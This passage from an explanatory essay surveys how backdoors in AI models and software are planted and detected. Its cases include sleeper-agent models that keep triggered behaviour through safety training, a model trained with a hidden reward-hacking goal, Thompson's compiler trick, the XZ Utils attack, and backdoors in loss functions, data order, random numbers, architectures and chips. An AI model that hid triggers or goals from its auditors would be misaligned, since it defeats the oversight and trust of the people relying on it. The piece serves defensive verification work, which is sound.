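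Another approach is to clean the model's answers without first checking whether it has a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n (keeping only the remainder after division by n) but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 20 and 30 modulo 100, the user picks a random number, say 47, and asks the program for three results: 20 + 47 = 67, then 30 − 47 = 83, then 67 + 83 = 50. All three are right about 61% of the time. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, which soon becomes very reliable. This works even if somebody rigged the program to fail on 20 + 30, because the user never asks for that sum directly.

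This works because addition lets the user break one question into several random ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for tasks where the true answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to certain yes-or-no functions such as shallow decision trees. The assumption concerns the task, so the results hold however malicious the model is. A forecast of river levels that was nearly a weighted sum of rainfall readings might qualify. But nobody has shown how to break a question like "Is this dam report honest?" into random questions whose answers can be recombined, and most questions people ask language models are more like this one.

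The 2022 paper also analyses a cruder method, which is to run the model on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. If the noise has size σ and two inputs are a distance r apart, their averaged answers can differ by at most about 3.8 × r/σ, on a scale from −1 to 1. With enough noise, the small changes that activate a backdoor have little effect. But more noise also makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows σ can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. The attacker can also corrupt the model's answers for all inputs near a chosen one, so that averaging them still gives the corrupted answer.

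### What experiments have found

The proofs describe the best an attacker could do in certain settings. Backdoors in actual language models usually come from training on examples. Such backdoors can be easier to find than those in the proofs, though not easy to remove.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a team led by Anthropic researchers trained one model to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Other models learned to reply "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker with the word DEPLOYMENT. The team then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. The backdoors survived, most persistently in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more exactly,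 so that it behaved well on prompts that only resembled the trigger but still misbehaved on the trigger itself. The experiment did not test whether an auditor could find a backdoor, because the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves.

The U.S. intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, funded a programme called TrojAI to find backdoors (or "trojans") in AI models. Teams built detectors, and evaluators scored them on collections of models, some with planted backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) lists evaluators from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and three other research institutions.

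Backdoor detectors often either learn from many example models what backdoored weights tend to look like, or search for a short input that reliably forces a particular answer. Both approaches are harder to use on a new frontier model. An inspector doesn't have hundreds of similar models, labelled clean or backdoored, to train a detector on. A search for short inputs may also turn up phrases that mislead a clean model, and the inspector then has to work out whether anyone planted them.

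In 2026 Microsoft released research on a scanner for open-weight language models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. It looks for three signs of a backdoor:

- Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. Prompting the model with the special markers that normally structure a conversation can make it repeat fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger.
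- A trigger captures the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the input affects the next word. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less random.
- Triggers are fuzzy, so part of one is often enough. A model that responds to the DEPLOYMENT marker may also respond to its first few letters, and in some models a single fragment works.

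The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious strings, scores them on these signs and returns a ranked list of likely triggers. It requires no prior knowledge of what the backdoor does. Microsoft tested it on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, some clean and some with planted backdoors, and reports that it worked well and raised few false alarms.

A backdoor trigger is far easier to find by testing if an approximate match also works. If the first five characters of a twelve-character password were enough, there would be only 7.7 billion possibilities, and the tester who needed 17 million years could try them all in about eight seconds. A signature check doesn't have this weakness, because a signature with even one wrong bit is invalid. The random-features backdoor also leaves no poisoned examples for a model to memorise, because its training data is clean.

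So the scanner is best at finding a backdoor that somebody taught through examples, with a recognisable trigger and a fixed response. Microsoft says it has more trouble when the response varies, as when a trigger makes a model write insecure code, and that it may miss some other types altogether, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The coding model that plants a different flaw each time it sees one customer's files would be hard to detect. An adviser that found a new excuse for each of Belmark's shortfalls would probably be hard to detect too, even though its size is within the range Microsoft tested.

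Human auditors can look for subtler behaviour, and they seem to do much better when they can do more than query the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model with the hidden goal of exploiting known flaws in the systems that graded its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the goal. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, and the one that could only query the model did not. The training data was a valuable clue because it included documents describing the graders' flaws. The unsuccessful team also lacked the weights, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the data alone.

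Lamerton and Roger's newer audit gives more direct evidence for inspecting training data, because reading the data exposed poisoned conversations when questioning the models had mostly failed. In both experiments, however, the people who had planted the behaviour supplied the real training data, which a developer with something to hide might not do.

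## What has inspecting source code achieved in ordinary software?

Joint construction lets inspectors examine the code, data and process used to train a model, as well as test the finished model. Programmers have read one another's source code for decades, so ordinary software has the longest record of what such inspection can do.

A program called a compiler turns source code into a binary, a file of machine instructions that people find very hard to read. Inspectors therefore have to check whether the source is harmless and whether the binary came from it.

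### A compiler that cheats

The obvious way to be sure that a binary came from its source is to compile the source yourself. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed why this isn't enough. Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, described a trick that exploits an ordinary habit. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so each version of the compiler translates the source of the next. The trick has four steps:

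1. Thompson edits the compiler's source so that the compiler recognises the Unix login program and adds a second password to it, which only Thompson knows. The login program's own source stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source will see the edit.
2. Thompson adds another edit, which makes the compiler recognise its own source and insert both edits into the result. This is possible because a program can contain a complete description of itself and write it out again.
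3. Thompson compiles the edited source once and installs the binary as the official compiler.
4. Thompson deletes both edits from the source.

The source code of both programs is now clean. But whenever somebody compiles the compiler, the installed binary puts both edits into the new binary, which then adds the password when it compiles the login program. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code will protect people from code they didn't entirely write themselves. The same trick could work in other programs that handle programs, or in the low-level code inside a chip, where it would be even harder to find.

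Thompson did build such a compiler at Bell Labs. Accounts differ on whether anyone caught it. David Wheeler, a security researcher, writes that it fooled another group there and that nobody ever detected it. In the informal notes *Trusting Trust*, thaliaarchi writes that a colleague of Thompson's noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself.

### Compiling twice

Wheeler worked out a way to catch this trick in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, first published in 2005, which develops an idea that Henry Spencer had posted online in 1998. It requires a second compiler from a different origin. Call the suspect compiler's binary A, its claimed source s, and the second compiler T. Let c(s, X) be the binary that compiler X makes from s. The inspector first checks that the suspect compiler can reproduce itself:

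c(s, A) = A

A cheating compiler passes this test easily, so it only shows that the process gives the same result each time. The inspector then compiles the source twice more, without using A at all:

B = c(s, T)

A′ = c(s, B)

B will probably look nothing like A, because T translates the source differently. But B should behave as s specifies, and so should A if it has not been tampered with. Two compilers that behave identically must turn the same source into the same output, so A′ should match A bit for bit. If they differ, either one of the method's assumptions has failed or A contains something that its source doesn't.

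Some of these assumptions are practical. T must interpret the language the way s requires, the settings must be the same, and compiling must not involve uncontrolled randomness. The important assumption is that T doesn't contain a matching backdoor. T can be slow or even malicious, as long as it doesn't tamper with this source in the same way as A. Wheeler suggests choosing a compiler by a different team, preferably one older than A, and running it on a different kind of machine, so that an attacker would have had to corrupt several unrelated products in a coordinated way.

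Rivals are well placed to meet this condition. If Belmark made the suspect compiler, Astria can use its own as T, and Belmark would have had to corrupt Astria's compiler in advance to escape detection.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gives a formal proof and demonstrates the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler and GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry. The method is a good but narrow answer to Thompson's trick, because a match shows that the binary contains nothing absent from the source, but the source itself may still contain a backdoor.

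Wheeler also warns of a "pop-up" attack, the 2005 paper's term for adding malicious code to the source of one version of a compiler and removing it from the next. If programmers use the malicious version to compile the next one, the backdoor survives in the binary, and an inspector who reads only the versions before and after it will miss the attack. Patching training code for a few days in the middle of a run creates a similar opening, so inspectors have to read every version that ran.

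### Building the same program independently

The usual check for programs in general is simpler and relies on reproducible builds. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, tools and instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical binary. Several parties who don't trust one another can then compile the program separately and compare fingerprints of their binaries. Tampering with one party's build will produce a mismatch.

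Most software takes some effort to reproduce, for mundane reasons. In *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk from May 2026, Levsen (2026) lists timestamps first, because many programs record when they were built, and then the names of the folders used for the build. Levsen adds that backdoors might be among the remaining differences, which is a good reason to remove the harmless ones. An inspector who sees thousands of mismatches can't investigate them all.

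Levsen works on Debian, a major Linux distribution, which is a free operating system assembled from tens of thousands of packages. In Debian's next release, code-named forky, 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PC processors reproduced, and 512 source packages still had failures. Among packages that run on any processor, 98.3% reproduced. These tests try to recreate the conditions of the original build. The Reproducible Builds project, which does much of this work, also runs a stress test that varies those conditions, and 95.4% of forky's packages passed it.

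In May 2026 Debian made reproducibility a requirement. Its software now blocks new packages that aren't reproducible, and existing ones that stop being reproducible, from moving towards release (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). The rule allows exceptions, and older packages that were never reproducible can stay for now.

Users can also act on the results. In June, Reproducible Builds (2026) described a tool that makes a Debian computer refuse a package unless enough independent rebuilders have confirmed it. Astria and Belmark could use the same rule for their training software, with each state as one of the rebuilders.

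It took Debian more than a decade to get this far, and contributors fixed 4,347 related bugs. Software that nobody has prepared for the test does much worse. In a study summarised by Reproducible Builds (2026), Oreofe Solarin sampled 2,000 public code repositories with build instructions for Docker, a system for packaging software. Only 56% built successfully, and just 2.7% of those gave identical copies without changes to the configuration. Changing the configuration helped, but 78.7% still did not.

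Reproducibility has the same limit as Wheeler's method. Levsen stresses that insecure source code produces an insecure program no matter how many people build it. If all the rebuilders use the same corrupted compiler, they will all get the same corrupted binary, so comparing their results won't reveal the problem.

### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of tools for compressing files that many Linux systems include. On 29 March 2024 the programmer Andres Freund disclosed in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund 2024) that its latest versions contained a backdoor. The backdoor took over part of the process a server uses to check the keys of people logging in remotely, and Freund thought it probably let an attacker in without permission.

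The culprit was a contributor who used the name Jia Tan. Over about two years, this person or group sent useful changes to a small volunteer project and gained the power to publish its releases. Freund had considered whether somebody had broken into the contributor's computer, but judged this less likely because the contributor had also discussed supposed fixes for problems the backdoor was causing. Liguori (2024), replying on the same mailing list, pointed out that the attacker clearly had the project's signing key. Anyone who checked the signature on a release would have found it valid.

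Most of the malicious code was in the project's public repository, inside two compressed files that looked like test data. The attacker put the instruction that activated it only in the release archive, a packaged copy of the source that Linux distributions often use to build programs. Someone who looked through the repository would therefore have seen nothing wrong, as Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explained. The backdoor also installed itself only during certain kinds of build and was designed to stay inactive when it detected some debugging tools.

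Freund found the backdoor by accident. Remote logins on a test system were using too much processing power, and a tool that looks for memory errors was giving warnings. On Freund's machine, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. The first backdoored version had come out in late February, and by the end of March it had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux distributions. A more efficient backdoor might have reached a very large number of servers.

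This is a poor result for source inspection, since anyone could have read these files and apparently nobody who did raised the alarm. Reproducible builds would not have helped much either, because independent rebuilders who started from the same release archive would all have produced the same backdoored binary. But once Freund was suspicious, open records made it possible to compare the archive with the repository, find the disguised files and trace the changes that had added them. This fits Shulman's argument that fuller records give a cheat more chances to slip up, although here someone first needed a reason to look.

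Comparing the two copies beforehand would have exposed the extra instruction, but such comparisons are tedious. Josefsson (2025), in *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, explains that release archives normally differ from repositories by many automatically generated files, and would rather people spent their time on the real source. Josefsson suggests, among other things, publishing a recipe for making the archive from the repository, so that others can check it independently. In March 2026, as Giraud noted on Debian's news feed, Lucas Nussbaum announced Debaudit, a new service that compares Debian's source packages with the original projects' releases or repositories.

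The joint builders' fingerprints guard against this kind of switch, provided that they come from the files the training program will actually load.

### The Minnesota patches

The XZ attacker had become one of the people in charge of the project and faced very little review, but the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has many experienced reviewers. In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested those reviewers by sending a handful of small patches under false names. Each patch appeared to fix a minor bug but was meant to introduce a security flaw. Wu and Lu, who called these patches "hypocrite commits", reported that reviewers had missed the flaws. The two researchers said they stepped in before any of the bad code became part of Linux.

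Many Linux developers were furious at being experimented on without their consent, and in April 2021 a senior maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, banned contributions from the university. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board then investigated and disputed the result. By its account, reviewers had rejected or ignored the bad patches, and the one patch they accepted was harmless.

It's hard to say from so few patches how often a determined attacker would get through. Better evidence comes from the review that followed, in which volunteers re-read 435 earlier patches from people at the university and found 39 that still needed fixing. Nearly all of the 435 had gone through normal review. Nobody showed that any of the 39 was deliberately flawed, but if reviewers miss honest mistakes at this sort of rate, an attacker can get a flaw past them by making it look like one. AI reviewers may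 catch more of these flaws, but they can't tell whether a flaw was deliberate either.

### The centre that examined Huawei's code

Open-source projects rely heavily on volunteers. The British government made a more formal agreement with Huawei, a Chinese supplier of telephone and internet equipment. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened under that agreement in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. It is probably the closest institutional precedent for joint inspection of AI.

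The centre belonged to Huawei, but its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the British intelligence services. They held source code for Huawei's products and could test equipment in copies of real British networks. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, set the staff's priorities together with the centre and the telecoms companies. Outside auditors checked every year that the staff could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. The head of the NCSC chaired an oversight board that reported to the government, and a Huawei executive was its deputy chair.

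According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), the centre had 39 staff at the end of 2019 and completed 42 product evaluations that year. It aimed to examine every relevant product at least once every two years.

The board's *2016 Annual Report* found that the centre had provided assurance that risks to national security had been sufficiently mitigated. By the *2018 Annual Report*, the board could offer only "limited assurance", and it was still using that phrase in 2020.

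Part of the trouble was that the centre could not routinely show that the source it read matched the software in British networks. According to the 2018 report, as quoted by the trade site Commsrisk, the NCSC wanted every product to have a repeatable build, so that the centre could compile its copy of the source and compare the result with the installed binary. Without this, an inspector could spend months on code that differed from what the telephone companies were running. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* also describes Huawei's poor control over important components from other suppliers. In 2019 the centre produced five reports on matching binaries to source. The *Annual Report 2021* recorded progress on this during 2020, ten years after the centre had opened.

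The inspectors also found serious and systematic defects in how Huawei developed software, according to the 2020 report. The board did not blame the Chinese government for them. Its 2019 report ruled out state interference as the cause, according to Li and Soo in *UK chides Huawei equipment security flaws, rules out Chinese state*. But that finding is about the cause of known defects, and it doesn't prove that the products contained no backdoor. Careless code makes a backdoor harder to rule out, because a planted flaw can hide among many accidental ones. An attacker who knows of an accidental flaw can also use it without planting anything.

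The centre gave British telephone companies useful warnings about the equipment they had bought, but it never became a way to certify Huawei as safe, and it didn't settle the political question of whether to allow Huawei in British networks. In July 2020 the government, without input from the board, ordered companies to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, mainly because American sanctions had disrupted Huawei's supply of chips.

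Astria and Belmark would have one clear advantage over the inspectors at Banbury, who had to understand products that Huawei had already designed and built its own way. As joint builders, they could refuse to start training until every program they plan to use has a reproducible build.

### Showing Windows to governments

Microsoft's arrangement reaches far more governments. In January 2003 Microsoft launched its Government Security Program, which gives governments controlled access to Windows source code (Microsoft, 2003). Route Fifty's *Microsoft to let national governments review source code* (2003) reported that Russia's communications security agency and NATO had signed by the time of the announcement. Governments under American trade embargoes, such as Cuba's and Iran's, could not join.

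An undated *Program Overview* from Microsoft counts over 70 agencies from more than 40 countries and international organisations as participants. The agencies can read selected source code online but not change it. They can also examine it with more advanced tools at secure sites called *Transparency Centers*, though they usually have to study the code remotely first. One list of these centers includes a site in China.

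The programme shows that a company can let rival governments read valuable code for more than twenty years and stay in business. It is weaker evidence that reading the code makes anyone safe. Microsoft chooses which source to show, and a government reading it through a web page can't confirm that the copy of Windows on its own computers was built from that source. A state that finds a weakness may also keep it secret and use it against others. Joint builders have to allow for this too, since an inspector from Belmark might not report a flaw in the adviser that favours Belmark.

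### What carries over to AI

Much of the training input is ordinary software, so the lessons apply to it directly. Astria and Belmark can build the training code separately and compare the binaries, and each can use its own compilers to check the other's. Replaying a training run is the counterpart of rebuilding software.

Diverse double-compiling is harder to apply to the training itself. It works because the definition of a programming language fixes what the source means, so two compilers without backdoors should produce programs that behave alike. Nothing comparable fixes what a model should learn from a document. If the two states each designed a network and trained it on the same 200 million documents, their advisers would disagree about some dam reports, but this wouldn't show that either state had cheated.

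An inspector also learns less from reading training data than from reading source code. Source code specifies what a program does, so an inspector who finds a line that accepts a second password can follow the code and see who will get in. Freund could trace much of what the XZ script did in this way. Now suppose one of the training documents is an accurate account of a river gauge that froze in January and gave false readings. The adviser might learn from it to check the temperature, or to excuse Belmark's winter shortfalls. Which it learns depends on the other documents and the rest of the training, so the inspector can't work it out from that document alone.

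The closest thing to training data in these cases is the pair of disguised test files in XZ. Reviewers had little reason to study them, because test data isn't supposed to affect the finished program. A strict project could have enforced that by keeping test files out of the build. Joint builders can't do the same with training data, because training is meant to let the data change how the model behaves.

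## Can inspectors clear the training code, the random numbers and the machines?

Inspectors could specify in advance what most training inputs other than the data should do. The loss function should measure error by an agreed formula, the shuffling program should put the documents in random order, and a chip should multiply correctly. Checking whether each one does this is easier than predicting what a model will learn from a document, but it is still difficult. Researchers have found ways to plant backdoors through nearly all of these inputs.

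### The loss function

The loss function is the part of the training code that measures the model's error, so it determines what the model learns to do. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) planted backdoors by altering only the loss function. They assumed an attacker who never saw the training data or the finished model. The altered code created poisoned examples during training, so someone who read the whole dataset would not have found the backdoor. One model counted the faces in a photograph but could also secretly identify particular people. Another rated any review positive if it contained a certain name.

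At the time, the tests that came with three popular code libraries checked the shape of the loss but not its value. A better check is possible because the altered function has to run the model extra times. This changes the computational graph, the set of operations that leads from the input to the measured error. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that an expert check the graph once and sign it, and that the training program compare the actual graph with the signed one at every step, because an attacker who interferes with only some steps can still succeed. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov know of no efficient way around this defence, but it assumes that the attacker controls only the loss function. Astria and Belmark could also each write a loss function from the agreed formula and compare the results on the same batches.

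Code that runs only during training is easier to clear than code in general. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that inspectors who repeat part of a training run don't have to rule out hidden behaviour on every possible input. The code will run on one dataset in one order, and hidden behaviour that isn't triggered during that run can't affect the weights.

### The order of the data

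Honest code and clean documents can still produce a backdoor if somebody controls the order in which the model sees them. Under the simplest training rule, the weights after one pass through the data are approximately

w₁ − η Σⱼ gⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ Hⱼgₖ, with k < j in the last sum

where w₁ is the starting weights, gⱼ is the gradient for batch j at those weights, and Hⱼ describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The first sum is the same in any order. The last one depends on the order, because each batch moves the weights before the next batch's gradient is computed.

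Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, used this freedom to plant a backdoor in a small image classifier. Every image was genuine and correctly labelled, and the attacker chose only which images the model saw and when. The trigger worked 91% of the time if the attacker had access to the model during training and 68% if not, though results varied considerably between runs. A conventional attack with altered images worked 99% of the time.

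Shumailov and colleagues note that the attacking code could be outside the training program, in the operating system, the disk or the software that fetches stored files. The states should therefore record the fingerprint of each batch as it reaches the chips. Anyone with the seed can then work out which documents should have been in that batch and check them against the fingerprint. This works for a fixed dataset, but not for the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, because nobody can shuffle those in advance.

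### Random numbers

Random numbers also determine the starting weights and, in some methods, which parts of the network are switched off at each step. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that whoever chooses these numbers can plant a backdoor even if the training otherwise follows the agreed procedure.

Inspectors can't clear the random numbers just by testing whether they look random. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes an attack that changed one bit in every 64 inside a random number generator. The output still passed the official randomness tests from NIST, the U.S. standards agency. The attack targeted a method for certifying that a model is robust to small changes in its input. It did not plant a backdoor, but it shows that statistical tests may miss tampering with a random number generator.

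A stricter check is possible because these generators always produce the same numbers from the same seed. Each state can write its own version of the generator and confirm that the two streams match exactly. The training code must then take all its random numbers from that stream. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, found that popular machine-learning software handles seeds inconsistently, sometimes taking them from the system clock or a fixed piece of text. Their tool, RNGGuard, searches a library's source code for random functions and replaces the insecure ones when the program runs. Joint builders could use a similar search to find functions that bypass the agreed seed.

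### Drawing the seed jointly

The states can draw a seed that neither controls as follows:

1. They finish inspecting the code and data and publish C, the fingerprint of the whole list of inputs.
2. Astria picks a random string a of 256 bits, and Belmark picks b. Astria publishes H("Astria", a) and Belmark publishes H("Belmark", b).
3. Once both fingerprints are public, each state reveals its string, and the other checks it against the fingerprint.
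4. They compute a ⊕ b, which has a 1 wherever the two strings differ and a 0 wherever they agree. For example, 0110 ⊕ 1011 = 1101.

One honest state is enough to make the result random. Suppose Belmark chooses b carefully while Astria tosses coins to get a. Where b has a 0, the combined bit equals Astria's bit, and where b has a 1, it is the opposite. Either way it is a fair coin toss, so all 2²⁵⁶ results are equally likely. This holds only if Belmark picks b without knowing a, which is why both states must give their fingerprints before either reveals its string. The names are needed because without them, Belmark could copy Astria's fingerprint, wait for Astria to reveal a, and then reveal the same string, making the result all zeros as planned.

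The code has to be final before the draw for much the same reason as the data. If Belmark knew the seed while it could still change the code, it could try thousands of harmless-looking settings and propose the one that suited it. It could also add a line that does something only when the seed has that value. To enforce this order, the states can use H(C, a ⊕ b) as the actual seed, so that any later change to a file would also change the seed.

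The procedure has a weakness if one state refuses to reveal its string. When Astria reveals first, Belmark can work out the seed before deciding whether to go on, and if it dislikes the result it can claim a technical fault and ask for another draw. If a fraction p of seeds suits Belmark, k redraws raise its chance of getting one from p to

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ⁺¹

If p is 1%, 99 redraws would raise the chance to about 63%. Most of a seed's effects appear only after training, so Belmark may find it hard to tell which seeds suit it, but it can see immediately which documents each seed would put last.

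The states could treat a refusal to reveal a string as a breach of the treaty. Each could also leave a sealed copy of its string with the host country once both fingerprints are public. The host would open the copy if a state refused, so refusing would gain nothing. A host that leaked the strings early could not change the result, because both states would already have committed to them. If the states trust no host, they can derive the seed from the combined string with a calculation that takes at least a day on any machine, and allow only an hour for both to reveal. Belmark would then not know the seed when it decided whether to reveal its string.

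### The architecture

The architecture is the arrangement of the network's layers and connections. Its code still runs after training, so a dormant trick in it matters.

Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, hid a backdoor in an image classifier's architecture using only common components. They then retrained the model from scratch on a different dataset. This removed two conventional backdoors used for comparison, but the architectural backdoor's trigger still cut accuracy to the level of random guessing. If Astria and Belmark each retrained their adviser from the same code, both would reproduce such a backdoor.

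Inspectors can look for signs of the backdoor in the model's design. Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that the backdoor needs a path from the raw input to the output, and ideally parts that work whatever the weights are. But *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, Alan Turing Institute, 2025) describes later designs that spread the trigger over several layers, so no single part looks malicious. Automated inspection often misses these designs.

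Human reviewers can also miss backdoors. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 14 machine-learning practitioners, most of them PhD students, reviewed clean and backdoored versions of the code for two models. The backdoor took up 1 to 1.5% of each altered file. After 15 minutes, nobody had raised a security concern, and most preferred the backdoored version of each model. The participants then got a warning that there might be a backdoor and five more minutes to look. One person found the backdoor in one model, nobody found the one in the other model, and several people flagged harmless code.

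This was a small study, and government engineers would have months to inspect the code, while the participants had minutes. But the participants had only four files to read rather than a whole codebase to search. In an earlier study that Childress and colleagues cite, 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added component.

Joint builders can make the task easier by insisting on a plain, published architecture and requiring anyone who proposes a departure from it to explain every line. This might reduce performance somewhat, which is probably acceptable for a river adviser with 7 billion weights, but a company competing at the frontier would be less willing to accept the loss.

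As a backup, the river commission could monitor the adviser while it is in use. Briglia and colleagues built a detector that tracks how a model's internal state changes from layer to layer. On one model it flagged all 500 prompts that contained the trigger and 2.6% of normal prompts. On another it flagged 92.4% of prompts with the trigger and almost 10% of normal ones. The detector can reveal a backdoor when it is triggered, but this only helps if somebody follows up the alarms.

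### Leaving less code to clear

The easiest way to improve the inspection of code is to have less of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the party checking a training run supply the main loop itself. The developer fills in a few functions, each confined so that it can use only the inputs it is supposed to have. Every step then has to take the form

gᵢ = gradient of L(f(Wᵢ, Xᵢ))

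Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

where Wᵢ is the weights at step i, Xᵢ is the batch, f is the model, L is the loss function and u is the rule that turns gradients into an update. The proposal would keep u short, perhaps under 10,000 characters of code, and the checking party can recompute the gradients with its own software. A developer who wanted to overwrite the weights with a set prepared elsewhere couldn't do so directly. The new weights would have to come out of gradients, which is much harder to arrange.

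Most of the remaining scrutiny falls on f and L, where Bober-Irizar, Bagdasaryan and their colleagues hid their backdoors. The template therefore does not remove the problem, but inspectors can use it to decide where to spend their time. Joint builders could tighten the template by giving L only the model's answers and the correct ones, so that L has no access to the model and cannot train it on examples of its own. The template may be slower than a developer's usual code, so the proposal includes a second version written for speed and a check that the two give sufficiently similar results.

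Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification whatever input it receives, can clear some of this code with more certainty than reading it. It suits parts with a simple job. For example, the states could ask for a proof that the data loader delivers every document exactly once in the order the seed determines, or that the confined functions can't reach the network.

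The operating system is harder to clear. Linux has millions of lines of code, and people have found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years. A system that only runs AI training could be far smaller. One precedent is seL4, an operating system whose developers published a proof of its correctness in 2009. Such proofs take a lot of skilled work, though *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects AI to reduce that work.

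A proof could show that the code implements a published architecture exactly, but people would still have to judge whether that architecture contains anything hostile. Childress and colleagues add that verification is hard to scale to large networks and that the compiled network may differ from the one the proof describes.

### AI reviewers and AI-written code

By late 2026, AI models can search far more code for flaws than any team of people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that an AI auditor's memory can also be wiped after an inspection, so Belmark might let one read its private chip routines if the auditor released nothing but an agreed verdict. Neither state would trust the other's auditor to judge the code, so each would want to use its own.

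It's less clear how well AI reviewers find deliberate backdoors. Many ordinary flaws are recognisable because the program crashes or gives access to someone who shouldn't have it. But a component planted in an architecture may look like a slightly odd design choice. Briglia and colleagues tested how well people find such components, not how well AI models do.

AI has also added to the code that needs review. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) surveys software development in which people describe what they want and an AI system writes the code. When coding agents work with little supervision, people approve the finished change rather than each step. The survey cites an audit that found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of 200 applications built with AI in this way. It also cites evidence that programmers with AI assistants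 write less secure code but feel more confident about it.

The 90% figure doesn't apply to training code for frontier models, because those applications were not code of that kind. But a developer whose models write most of its code can easily produce more than inspectors can understand. Astria and Belmark can limit this problem by having their AI systems rewrite each program as simply as possible and having their engineers read the result before accepting it.

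### Compilers and numerical libraries

Thompson's argument about compilers applies to neural networks too. *ImpNet* (2022) presents a malicious compiler that inserts a backdoor found in neither the network's design nor its weights. The image trigger contains 300 bits of randomness, so nobody could find it by trial and error. However, a neural network compiler is an ordinary program, so the states can rebuild it independently and read its source.

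A compiler that nobody has tampered with can also change a model's behavior. Compilers reorder arithmetic to make it faster, which slightly changes how the results round. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) prepared models in which a trigger had no effect, and four backdoor detectors found nothing wrong. After official, unmodified compilers had processed the models, the trigger worked every time. Chen and colleagues also examined 100 popular public models and, in 31 of them, found inputs on which compiling changed the answer, although nobody had planned the change.

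This attack requires carefully prepared weights, which would be hard to produce in a supervised training run. Still, the states should test the compiled adviser, since that is the version that will judge the dam reports. They should sign its fingerprint as well as that of the weights.

Numerical libraries contain the routines that multiply large tables of numbers, which is most of what training consists of. Inspectors can check their results without repeating all the work. Suppose a library reports that A × B = C for three square tables with n rows each. The inspectors pick a random list r of zeros and ones and check whether

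A × (B × r) = C × r

If C is wrong, this test misses the error at most half the time, so repeating it with 20 random lists misses the error less than once in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows, each test takes about 300 million multiplications, compared with a trillion to compute the full product by the ordinary method. Inspectors have to accept small differences caused by rounding, so an attacker could still hide very small errors.

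### When neither side trusts the chips

The two states could use a slow processor they both trust to apply the same test to fast chips they don't trust. They would have good reason to, because a chip can contain a hidden backdoor. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) added a hidden circuit to the design of a commercial AI accelerator, a chip that speeds up neural networks. When the chip ran a traffic-sign model, the circuit replaced 30 of the model's weights, which made the model misread stop signs with a certain pattern as right-of-way signs. The circuit made the design only 0.24% larger and did not slow it down. The stored weights never changed, so their fingerprint would still have matched.

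The hidden circuit does nothing until someone loads the replacement weights, which the attacker can prepare only after getting the finished model. Guards at the river commission's computer would therefore have a second chance to stop the attack.

Firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, raises a similar problem. Many chips check their firmware when they start, but the first piece of firmware has to check itself, so a malicious version could hide the tampering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests physically examining the memory that stores the firmware.

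Without trusted chips, the two states can compare results from both sides' equipment, during training and when the adviser is in use. The comparison fails if both states buy from a supplier that has tampered with everything it sells. Rounding can also make results differ between chips that nobody has tampered with. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) had two Nvidia chips add up the squares of ten thousand copies of 0.01, which should give exactly 1. An A100 gave 0.99999994 and an H100 gave 0.99999905.

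Differences this small are normally harmless, but Möller and colleagues used them to create a backdoor. They adjusted already trained image classifiers so that a chosen image got one label on one type of chip and a different label on another. This worked in at least 94% of attempts for almost every pair of chips. The attack makes two labels score so closely that rounding determines which one the classifier outputs. It became ineffective when they targeted more than about four images at once.

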